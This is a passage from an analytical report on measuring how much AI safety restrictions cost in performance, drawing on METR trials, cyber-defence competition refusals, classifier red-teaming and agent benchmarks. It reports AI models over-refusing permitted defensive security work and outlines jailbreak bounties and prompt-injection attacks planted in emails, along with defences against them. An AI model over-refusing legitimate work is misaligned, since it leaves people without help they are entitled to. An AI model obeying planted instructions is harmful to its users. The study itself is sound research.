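| 10% | 59% | 73% |

In the game's terms, limiting the agents to 100-hour tasks would reduce a speed-up from 3x to 2.3x, or from 5x to 3.4x.

These figures are illustrative. The curve passes through two points, one of which is a guess that a few people made after a two-hour role-play. It also compares different generations of AI rather than one AI with and without a restriction. A real 200-hour model restricted to 100-hour tasks might still do them faster and better than a model that can barely manage them, in which case the formula would overstate the loss.

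Few real restrictions shorten every task by the same proportion, so a full estimate would also have to account for the mix of tasks.

The effect of a restriction also depends heavily on what it slows down. Kwa sketches a future METR project that takes about 42 days. Agents work for about 8 hours of that time, and the remaining 1,000 hours or so go to human work, running tests and review. If a safeguard doubled the agents' 8 hours, the project would take less than 1% longer. If it instead added a two-day wait for approval, during which nothing else could happen, the project would take about 5% longer. A company that measured only how fast its agents ran would wrongly conclude that the first safeguard delayed the project more.

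METR could measure how much a particular rule slows research by having comparable teams play the same two days, some with the rule and some without it. The amount of work done would still be a matter of opinion, so this would have the same problems with adjudicators as matrix games. But the spreadsheets would show how people rearranged their work. For example, Kwa found that researchers would have to plan their projects so that the agents had long, well-defined jobs to do overnight. The agents might do 200 human hours of work before morning. A rule against running agents unattended would prevent this overnight work, but a benchmark that scores one task at a time might show no loss.

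### Self-estimates against measured time

The estimate of three to five times is the weakest part of all this, and METR had already found how badly people can judge such things. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on large software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A virtual coin flip then decided, for nearly all the tasks, whether AI was allowed.

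Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were less accurate than the developers', although the researchers offered the experts money for accuracy. The 34 economists predicted a 39% reduction, and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

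A ban on AI is the most extreme safety restriction, so we can read the trial as a test of how much people think a restriction slows work. If AI cuts working time by 24%, banning it makes the work take 32% longer, which is roughly what these developers would have predicted beforehand. According to the measurements, a ban would instead have saved them 16% of their time.

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation with the actual times of 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But they misjudged how AI affected those times, and screen recordings suggest one reason. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

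The slowdown result applies to early 2025. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are very old models by now, on mature projects where their own expertise was hard to beat. Becker and colleagues say the result doesn't mean AI fails to help in other settings. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, estimates what repeated trials might find if results varied between them as much as they do in medicine and economics. The estimates range from tasks taking 55% less time to taking 193% more, even with no further progress in AI.

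### What changed in the follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer AI tools and more developers. Ten came from the original study and 47 were new, and between them they worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, give the results alongside the earlier one:

| Developers | Change in task time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
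|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The point estimates have moved from a slowdown to a speed-up, but both new intervals include zero. METR (2026) considers the data only very weak evidence about the size of the change and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger.

The main difficulty was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Some developers ran several agents at once or did other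 work while an agent was busy, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

A trial of a safety restriction could easily run into the same problem, because the people who would lose the most from the restriction have the most reason to stay out of the trial or to keep their most affected work out of it. The trial would then underestimate how much the restriction reduces performance.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) later avoided some of these problems by letting every participant use AI and calculating the speed-up from measured results. Participants were randomly given either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and all had to make the same program for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active human work to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a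 single task, and the two models differ in much more than their safeguards. Running the same test on one model, with and without its safeguards, would measure a capability tax directly.

### Faster work and more valuable work

An organisation may need to know how much AI increases the value of its work, which even an accurate estimate of speed doesn't measure. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR explains that people use AI for extra jobs that have become easy, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data, and that many of these jobs don't matter very much.

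METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial and corrected for its findings. The players in Kwa's exercise also worked at METR, so they may have been more careful than most people. However, they were judging an AI that none of them had ever used, and even the developers in the trial, who had just spent weeks using theirs, misjudged its effect.

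Records of real output avoid some of these problems. In a later analysis, Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In Kwa's simplest model, research output grows as code output raised to the power β, where β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β was 0.5, research output per person would be 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times its earlier level. By the same calculation, a safeguard that cut code output by 10% would reduce research output by about 5%.

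This estimate at least starts from something Anthropic counted, but it is still unreliable. AI may write longer code for the same job, and people may write code that hardly anybody needs. Kwa calculates that the extra length alone could reduce the speed-up to a factor of about two. Some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

Estimates based on a company's internal data can also be too imprecise to show how much a safeguard slows research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying how fast the company was improving its models. The central estimate was about twice the previous pace, but estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A 5% slowdown from a safeguard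 would be undetectable in a range that wide.

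## Live attack-and-defence exercises

When an AI model refuses to help defenders in a live cyber exercise, they lose time while a real attack continues. The organisers score the exercise, so a capability tax could in principle show up as lost points. The main study of refusals in such an exercise counted the refusals but did not report their effect on the scores.

### Refusals at a student competition

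At the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students defend live systems against professional attackers. In March 2026, Campbell and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published an analysis of 2,390 prompts from student defenders. The students had permission to do everything they were asking about, so a perfect safeguard would have refused none of the prompts.

The prompts went to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights Meta has published. Together they refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The paper doesn't say whether all three received the same prompts. If they didn't, differences in the prompts could explain some of the gap in refusal rates.

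The rates varied much more by task:

| Task | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker uses them) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis (reading records of what happened on a system) | 0% |

Wording also seemed to affect refusals. The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained at least one of eleven attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. They also refused more often when told that the work was authorised, rejecting 21.8% of prompts with phrases like "blue team" and 11.6% of those without. When a prompt had both an attack word and a sign of authorisation, they refused 50.0% of the time.

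Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations for the authorisation result. A justification may signal to the model that the request is sensitive, or the model may have learned that attackers often pretend to be authorised. Learning this would be fairly sensible, since a chatbot can't check who is typing, but it would still leave honest defenders worse off for explaining themselves.

### What counted as a refusal

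The researchers identified refusals by searching the answers for set phrases. Some of these, such as "I'm unable to", are good signs of a refusal. But an answer also counted as a refusal if it contained "potentially malicious" or "could be used for", phrases a helpful model would use when explaining a suspicious file. This would inflate the measured refusal rate for malware analysis in particular, and would hardly affect the rate for questions about firewall syntax.

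Three of the researchers checked the method by reading 200 answers and deciding by majority vote which were refusals. The phrase search flagged 50% of the answers as refusals, and the researchers flagged 35%. The two results matched for 80% of the answers. These figures mean that the search wrongly flagged 35 answers and missed five refusals.

The 50% is odd. If the search flagged 12.2% of all answers, a random sample of 200 should contain about 24 flagged answers, but this one had 100. The researchers may have drawn half the sample from the flagged answers and half from the rest, which would be a reasonable way to check a classifier, but the paper says only that the sample was random.

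If that is what happened, we can correct the overall rate. About 65% of the 291 flagged answers, or 189, would be real refusals. About 5% of the other 2,099, or 105, would be refusals that the search missed. The total is 294, or 12.3%, almost the same as the published figure. But the 5% comes from only five answers, and chance in that number alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 18%. A half-and-half sample also wouldn't support Campbell and colleagues' description of their rates as conservative upper bounds.

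The errors probably matter more for the comparisons. Under the same assumption, about a third of the flagged answers weren't refusals, and these false alarms would be most common where answers tend to mention danger. The phrase list therefore probably accounts for some, but not all, of the difference between malware analysis and log analysis.

It is also unclear which answers counted as refusals. According to the paper, the total includes soft refusals and "degraded assistance", meaning generic advice without usable detail. But Campbell's blog post, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (2026), says that 12.2% covers outright refusals and that including degraded answers would raise the figure. The blog post's account fits the phrase list better, because no phrase on the list would identify an answer that was merely vague.

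### Small numbers behind the large percentages

We can estimate the number of prompts in each group from the published rates. About 118 of the 2,390 prompts contained an attack word, and the models refused 36 of those. The other 255 refusals, or 88% of the total, were for prompts that contained none of the eleven words. About ten prompts had both an attack word and a sign of authorisation, so the 50% refusal rate for that group represents about five refusals.

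The paper's abstract compares prompts containing these words with "semantically equivalent" neutral ones, but the 30.5% and 11.2% come from different requests. People who write "exploit" are often asking for something riskier than people who don't. Some of the words are also quite ordinary, such as "dump", which anyone backing up a database may use.

The authorisation category has a similar problem. One match is enough, even with a weak sign such as "our network" or "defender", so a student asking how to configure Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, would seem to count as claiming authorisation.

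Campbell and colleagues ran a better test of authorisation by having prompts rewritten without the authorisation language. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, or about ten fewer refusals. But models don't always give the same answer twice, so if the researchers resubmitted only the refused prompts, as their description suggests, some would have been answered on a second try anyway. They don't report resubmitting the original wording as a control.

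They also trained programs to predict refusals. One program was given only whether a prompt contained attack words or signs of authorisation. When shown one refused and one answered prompt, it would pick out the refused one 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt would do so 83% of the time. So the models were mostly responding to something broader than the listed words, as the paper acknowledges. The blog post nevertheless calls vocabulary the strongest signal in the data.

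### From refusals to lost points

To infer a capability tax from refusals, we need to know how the refusals affected the defence. According to the paper's methods section, the researchers compared each team's refusal rate with its competition score using a Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings match, but the paper doesn't report the result.

Even a clear correlation would be hard to interpret. A strong team might ask harder security questions, receive more refusals and still win. A team that was already losing might ask more about malware because its machines were heavily infected. With ten teams, the correlation would also need to be about 0.65 or stronger to be statistically significant, so the analysis could easily miss a moderate effect.

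The dataset also doesn't record what students did after a refusal. They could reword the request, try another model or look up the answer. Because the researchers analysed every prompt as a separate one-turn conversation, a refusal followed ten seconds later by a good answer looks the same as one that delayed the team by an hour. The study had no unrestricted baseline either. Llama refused less often than Claude, but it is a different model, and its answers may have been worse.

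Refusals could do more damage when an AI agent works alone. Campbell and colleagues imagine an agent that has to respond to an intrusion, analyse the malware and harden the system. If the competition's rates applied to each step, refusals were independent, and any refusal ended the job, the agent would finish only 0.811 × 0.657 × 0.562 = 30% of its jobs. This is close to a worst case, because refusals tend to cluster, an agent can be built to try again, and when the safeguards on a newer model such as Fable 5 block a request, a weaker model answers it.

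The paper also argues that the restrictions burden only the defenders, because attackers can use models without safeguards while defenders in most organisations can't. That is plausible, and a small delay for one side may matter more in a contest than in ordinary work. But attackers also lose something if safeguards keep them from using the best models. The study had no data on the attackers' use of AI, so it can't show which side the restrictions hurt more.

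### Defenders and newer models

All three models date from 2024, and defenders now have much better ones with quite different safeguards. No comparable count of refusals seems to exist for the current models. The available evidence consists of company policy, a few tests and many complaints.

Anthropic's written policy has moved in the defenders' favour. After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block. The classifiers are meant to allow benign work such as log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering, and to block penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system with its owner's permission. If both sides in a student competition used Fable 5, the restrictions as written would hinder the attackers much more than the defenders.

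A category called "low-risk dual use" falls between those groups and includes finding weaknesses that other tools can already find. Anthropic says it still blocks a large fraction of these requests as a safety margin. A later Anthropic help page warns that the classifiers on its general models may interrupt malware analysis, even though reverse-engineering malware appears as benign on the July list.

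One practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK tested Fable 5 and found that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards significantly more often than the "roughly 5% false-positive rate" Anthropic had reported. But Anthropic's figure was the share of all sessions in which the safeguards triggered, and most sessions have nothing to do with security, so both findings could be right.

Complaints provide examples of blocked requests but no rates, because nobody knows how many similar requests went through without trouble. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes how Claude Code refused to help look for interesting patterns in the new configuration options of git, a standard tool for tracking changes to code. According to SC Media, users filed more than 30 reports in April 2026 about Claude Code blocking seemingly harmless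 content. Some of these users had an approved exemption for security work, but the system failed to recognise it.

Anthropic has more precise figures for what its safeguards stop than for how much they disrupt harmless work. When it brought back Fable 5, Anthropic said that a new classifier blocked a recently reported way around the safeguards in over 99% of cases. It also said that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1's safeguards were more precise than Fable 5's at launch but still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Defenders can therefore expect more interruptions with Fable 5.1 than with Opus 5, but can't estimate from these statements how much of their work the safeguards will disrupt.

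### Trusted access

If a typed claim of authorisation doesn't help, a company can ignore it and judge the request, or it can check who the user is. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the first approach and rates each request on five properties. Two measure potential harm, and two measure the benefit to defenders, including how often legitimate users make such requests. The fifth is technical complexity, which affects both sides.

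OpenAI and Anthropic have put more work into the second approach. In February, OpenAI launched a programme to give defenders fuller use of its models (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). By May it had three levels (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). The default GPT-5.5 has standard safeguards, verified defenders get a version that refuses less, and a small group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is more permissive still.

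OpenAI illustrates the difference between access levels with the example of a defender who wants a working demonstration of a published software flaw to check a fix. The default model blocks the request or offers a substitute, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the model builds the demonstration. If the defender asks for a test on a live system, the trusted-access model refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber runs the test.

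These examples show that the restriction affects real defensive work. They also show why counting refusals is a crude measure, because a version scanner may be all some defenders need. But OpenAI chose the examples, and its announcement gives no refusal rates. The security companies it quotes, including Cisco and SentinelOne, describe how much faster GPT-5.5 makes them. That is uplift over working without the model, so it doesn't show how much the default safeguards take away.

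OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and doesn't expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. Giving both models to comparable teams of defenders would therefore come fairly close to measuring a capability tax, though the extra training might have changed other things too.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, also has three tiers. The lowest, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis, kinds of work that the 2024 models often refused. The higher tiers add authorised attacks, up to tests of critical infrastructure such as power grids. Anthropic warns approved users that work their tier allows may still be refused or blocked but, like OpenAI, does not say how often this happens.

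Trusted access removes some of the capability tax but adds delays and conditions. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on the middle tier within two weeks, though high demand has made the middle-tier wait longer. Organisations must meet security requirements and generally have to let Anthropic retain their data. Neither the wait nor the conditions lower the model's performance once access is on, but a hospital that applies on the morning of an attack may have to manage with the default safeguards until the attack is over.

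### What paid red-teaming measures

AI companies also test safeguards by paying outsiders who get a model to give forbidden answers. These exercises can involve thousands of hours of human effort. Reports on them often include a figure for how much the safeguard reduces the model's performance, but the attackers do not produce that figure.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented case. The classifiers monitor both what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden subjects, which it calls a constitution. For this exercise, the constitution covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

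Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions the person got the model to answer. It paid out $95,000 in total. Anthropic estimated from usage logs and surveys that participants spent about 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

An AI grader scored each report by comparing its answers with those of a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the unrestricted model's detail. A capability tax is calculated by the same subtraction, but here the lost performance is on work that the safeguard is meant to prevent, so a large loss means the safeguard is working.

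The exercise can't measure how much the safeguard hurts performance on legitimate work, because participants did no such work. They earned prizes for breaking the safeguard, not for using the model productively. Refusals during the exercise were usually correct, so counting them wouldn't measure the loss either.

### The bill for ordinary users

The researchers separately tested how the classifiers affected ordinary conversations. The designers had put robustness first in the version that people attacked for thousands of hours, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would have made it nearly unusable.

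They then built better versions. One used the same constitution and refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. Another covered only chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The paper reports no human red-teaming of either new version. The researchers tested one on prompts saved from the exercise and the other with automated attacks. However, the abstract gives the 0.38-point and 23.7% figures just after the result of the human red-teaming, so a reader could easily assume that they describe the system used in that exercise.

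| System | How the researchers tested its strength | Refusals on ordinary traffic | Added computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | People, about 4,720 hours | About 44% | High |
| Improved, same constitution | Attacks saved from the exercise | About 1.74% | Lower than the prototype's |
| Improved, chemical weapons only | Automated attacks | 0.38 points more | 23.7% |
| Successor, January 2026 | People, about 1,736 hours | 0.05% | About 1% |

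The last row comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), except for its computing figure, which comes from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The successor saves computing by checking all traffic with a lightweight detector that reuses the model's own internal calculations. Only the roughly 5.5% of traffic that looks suspicious goes to a classifier that needs more computing. This time the researchers had people attack the same system whose drawbacks they measured, which makes it much easier to compare those drawbacks with the protection it provides.

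The size of the improvement depends partly on what the new system is compared with. Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The first figure is the increase in refusals in a sample of conversations for a classifier about chemical weapons, while the second is the share of all queries flagged by a classifier with a different constitution. Cunningham and colleagues set up a last-generation system for their own tests that refused 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the drop about 32%. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

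The reduction in computing is better supported. The final system needs 3.5% of the extra computing that the previous generation needed. If the earlier system added 23.7%, the new one would add about 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's "roughly 1%". For a company with a fixed number of chips, 23.7% more computing per answer means about 19% fewer answers, so this reduction could matter more to most users than the change in refusals.

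Despite the hours of red-teaming, the evidence on robustness is imprecise. Red-teamers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the new system, against 13 in 695,000 on the last-generation one. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with around a 12% chance of one or none. The result also depends on who is attacking. No participant in the prize programme fully broke one of the intermediate designs, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

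Refusal counts are more informative for these classifiers than for the models in the student competition, because a separate classifier doesn't change the answers it lets through, whereas safety training can make a model's answers vaguer without causing a refusal. So if the chemical-weapons classifier refused 0.38% more conversations, the direct loss is at most 0.38% of conversations, averaged over all users. It would be less if some of the refusals were justified. The loss would be higher for people asking about chemistry, and Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in false alarms on chemistry questions.

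The 0.05% comes from a month of "shadow deployment" on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the classifier ran in the background and recorded what it would have blocked. Counting refusals on real work this way is safe and takes little effort. But the users never saw those refusals, so the test can't show whether they would have reworded the question, gone elsewhere or given up.

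## Controlled agent benchmarks and scored games

An agent benchmark lets a tester give the same system the same task twice, once with a safety restriction and once without. A live exercise can't do this, because people remember what they did the first time.

### Running every task twice

In a paired comparison, the tester runs one model on one set of tasks under two conditions. The tools, time limit, computing budget and grader stay the same, and only the restriction changes. Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks this way:

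| | Solved with the restriction | Not solved with it |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without the restriction | 120 | 30 |
| Not solved without it | 10 | 40 |

The unrestricted agent solves 150 tasks (75%) and the restricted one 130 (65%), so the capability tax is 10 percentage points. The restriction made no difference to 160 of the tasks. The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the other 40. If b is the number solved only without the restriction, c the number solved only with it, and n the total, the standard error is:

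√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(40 − 2) / 200 = 3.1 points

The 95% interval is about twice that on either side, so the tax is 10 points plus or minus 6.

A reader with only the two totals would have to treat them as results from unrelated sets of tasks. The standard error would then be √(0.75 × 0.25/200 + 0.65 × 0.35/200), or 4.6 points, and the interval would widen to plus or minus 9 points. Narrowing it back to plus or minus 6 without pairing would take about 440 tasks per condition.

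There is also a simple test of whether the restriction had any effect. If it had none, a task whose result changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about once in 450 experiments.

Luck is the more likely explanation for the 10 tasks that the agent solved only with the restriction, since agents often fail a task they solved on an earlier run. The restriction may also have stopped the agent from wasting time on a forbidden approach. A tester can check for luck by running the unrestricted agent twice on the same tasks and counting how many results change. With several runs per task, the tester can compare success rates task by task, which removes much of the luck.

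It is hard to compare models with and without safeguards while holding everything else constant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1, with its safeguards on, scored 80.2% on OfficeQA, a test of finding and calculating figures in old US Treasury documents. Mythos 5, without those safeguards, scored 79.0%. The two models are from different generations, so the higher score for Fable 5.1 doesn't show that safeguards improve performance.

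Scores also depend on the tools a model is given. On the harder part of OfficeQA, Mythos 5 scored 67.1% in Anthropic's set-up, which supplies the documents as text. Databricks, the data company that made the benchmark, measured 57.9% for Fable 5 when the model had to read the pages as images. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are two versions of one model, so a reader could easily mistake the nine-point gap for the effect of safeguards.

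Changing the grader can distort results even more. On DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, the choice of AI judge can move scores by 10 to 25 points, though the ranking of systems stays the same. The computing budget also needs care, because more computing doesn't always improve scores. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, Fable 5.1 scored best at medium effort. At higher effort it made more small, unrequested changes, which the benchmark counts as failures.

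### Fable and Mythos as a natural pair

Because Fable and Mythos share one model, Anthropic's published scores for them come close to a paired comparison. It has released both scores for at least one benchmark in each generation:

| Version and benchmark | Mythos | Fable | Absolute tax | Relative tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 45% | 42% | 3 points | 7% |
| 5.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 points | 8.4% |
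| 5.2, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 75.3% | 74.6% | 0.7 points | 0.9% |

The last row comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. The taxes in the column are not good evidence of a trend, because the third benchmark is a different one, with 70 tasks taken from scientific research. The rise from 3 to 5.1 points is also too small to mean much, given the errors on each score.

Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 ten times on each of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks and Fable 5.1 fifteen times, for 660 and 990 runs. If every run were independent, the standard errors would be 1.9 and 1.6 points, which fits the range Anthropic gives. The 5.1-point gap between the models would then be about 2.1 times its standard error, just past the usual threshold for significance. Rounding both errors to two points lowers that figure to 1.8, which is below the threshold.

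This interval is probably too wide for these 66 tasks. If the model nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others, repeated runs vary less than the calculation assumes. The interval is too narrow for other tasks of the same kind. Suppose the safeguards made the model always fail three or four tasks and didn't affect the rest. A new set of 66 tasks might contain none of that sort, or seven, and the interval for the performance loss would run from about 0 to 10 points. Anthropic gives only averages, so outsiders can't tell how concentrated the loss is.

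Pairing the results by task would help most with the 5.2 scores. On two-thirds of the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, the previous generation succeeded either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from the choice of tasks, and the standard errors were 3.5 to 4.5 points. With errors that large, an unpaired gap of 0.7 points is compatible with the restrictions lowering the score by 10 points or raising it by nearly as much. Fable and Mythos faced the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would cancel most of that uncertainty.

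The size of the tax also depends on what happens after a safeguard intervenes. If it hands over a share s of the tasks, on which the main model would score a and the weaker fallback model b, then:

tax = s × (a − b)

If a tenth of tasks are handed over, a = 60% and b = 40%, the tax is 2 points. If the tester scores every handed-over task as zero, the tax rises to 6 points. Anthropic used both rules. On OSWorld, a benchmark of long computer tasks, it gave Fable 5.1 a zero wherever the safeguards were triggered, and it says this probably lowered the score. On most other benchmarks, Opus 4.8 finished the blocked cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 finished the blocked biology tasks. The formula also implies that the tax grows when the main model improves and the fallback doesn't, even if the filter is no stricter.

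Counting the attempts in which a safety restriction intervened can exaggerate its effect on the score. In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation. When Anthropic ran teams of Fable 5.1 agents on it, the fallback model, Opus 5, took at least one turn in 72% of the attempts but under 1% of all turns. Opus 5 scored 85.4% by itself, against 87.6% for a single Fable 5.1 agent. Going by those scores, even handing every turn to Opus 5 would have lowered the result by only about two points.

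The published pairs of scores omit the work on which the safeguards probably lower performance most. For cybersecurity and protein design, the 5.2 page lists only Mythos's scores, such as 76.3% on one security benchmark and 85.1% on designing proteins that bind to a target. A security firm deciding between using ordinary Fable and applying for Mythos would want the missing Fable scores. Terminal-Bench has no cybersecurity tasks, as paddo points out, so the 5.1-point loss is on work that the cyber safeguards were not meant to affect.

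Mythos isn't a fully unrestricted baseline either. During training, Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of the model with no safeguards. Mythos has looser rules in a few dangerous fields, but it was still trained to refuse malicious requests. The gap between Mythos and Fable therefore excludes any performance that this safety training may have removed.

### What safety training does to reasoning

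To measure the effect of training, researchers need a copy of the model from before that training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used s1.1-32B, an open model that had learned to reason at length before answering. They tested it before and after training it further on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses.

They tried two sets of responses. In DirectRefusal, each response is a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length before responding. The first three columns below show accuracy on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a broader mathematics test.

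| s1.1-32B | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

SafeChain lowered the model's average score by 7.1 points, a relative drop of 11%. DirectRefusal, which took about ten minutes of safety training on eight processors, lowered it by 30.9 points, or 49%. The model then scored below the ordinary chat model it had been built from, which averaged 40.8%, so it had lost everything it gained by learning to reason.

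The averages give AIME's 30 problems the same weight as MATH500's 500. If every question counts equally, the SafeChain tax falls to 5.2 points and the DirectRefusal tax rises to 36.8. The task mix therefore affects the measured tax here too, through weights that few readers would think to check.

Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in two more models, with an exception they don't dwell on. SafeChain lowered the science score of a model called LIMO by 8 points without making it safer, as its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. On the third model, a small version of DeepSeek's R1, SafeChain lowered the score by only one point, or two questions out of 198. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because a larger R1 model wrote the SafeChain answers, so the training text resembled what the small model would have written itself. But the small model's share of harmful answers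 fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

The experiment compares a model before and after training, so it can't separate the effect of learning to refuse from the effect of learning to reason briefly. Training on DirectRefusal taught both, and a model that stops reasoning after two sentences will do badly at mathematics whether or not it refuses dangerous questions. A third copy of the model, trained on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short reasoning, would have shown how much of the 31-point drop came from learning to refuse.

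Later researchers have mostly tried to eliminate the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts. RPSA freezes the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning and applies safety training to the rest. R1-ACT uses examples that prompt the model to apply its existing safety knowledge. The paper also lists a finding that shorter reasoning in the safety examples can improve the trade-off. This seems to conflict with the DirectRefusal result, so length alone probably isn't what matters.

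*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that such methods reduce the tax but leave a slight loss. In earlier work it describes, the most effective remedy was model merging, which here means blending a model's parameters from before and after the training.

*SAVeR²* (2026) proposes a three-stage method. The model first learns to reason about safety, then the developers select training questions of moderate difficulty, and finally they reward answers that pass checkable tests. The paper defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance, or zero if performance stays level or improves, which matters when comparing results.

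This counts chance losses but treats chance improvements as zero. If the true effect is zero and the measured difference has a standard error of 3 points, the average tax under this definition is 1.2 points. A method with no effect on performance would therefore appear to reduce it slightly, even when results are averaged over many benchmarks. Keeping the negative values avoids this bias.

### Defences against planted instructions

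Attackers can plant instructions in the emails or web pages an agent reads, which is known as prompt injection. Defences against it restrict what the agent does with untrusted text, and these restrictions can interfere with ordinary work.

The standard test is *AgentDojo*, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. It has 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and office-chat systems, and 629 security tests that combine these tasks with planted instructions. Code checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. The researchers could therefore run GPT-4o with and without each defence and measure the effect on both task performance and security.

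With no attack and no defence, GPT-4o completed 69% of the tasks. A detector that scanned incoming text for attacks cut this to about 41%, a relative drop of 40%. A filter that made the model choose its tools before reading any outside text raised completion to about 73%. Both defences cut the success rate of attacks from around half to below 10%, so the detector offered almost no more protection than the filter despite lowering task completion.

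A third defence simply repeated the user's request after each step. It stopped fewer attacks, but task completion rose to about 86%, probably because GPT-4o tended to lose track of the request during long tasks. Negative taxes like this one depend as much on a weak baseline as on the defence, so a newer model that already keeps track of the request might gain nothing.

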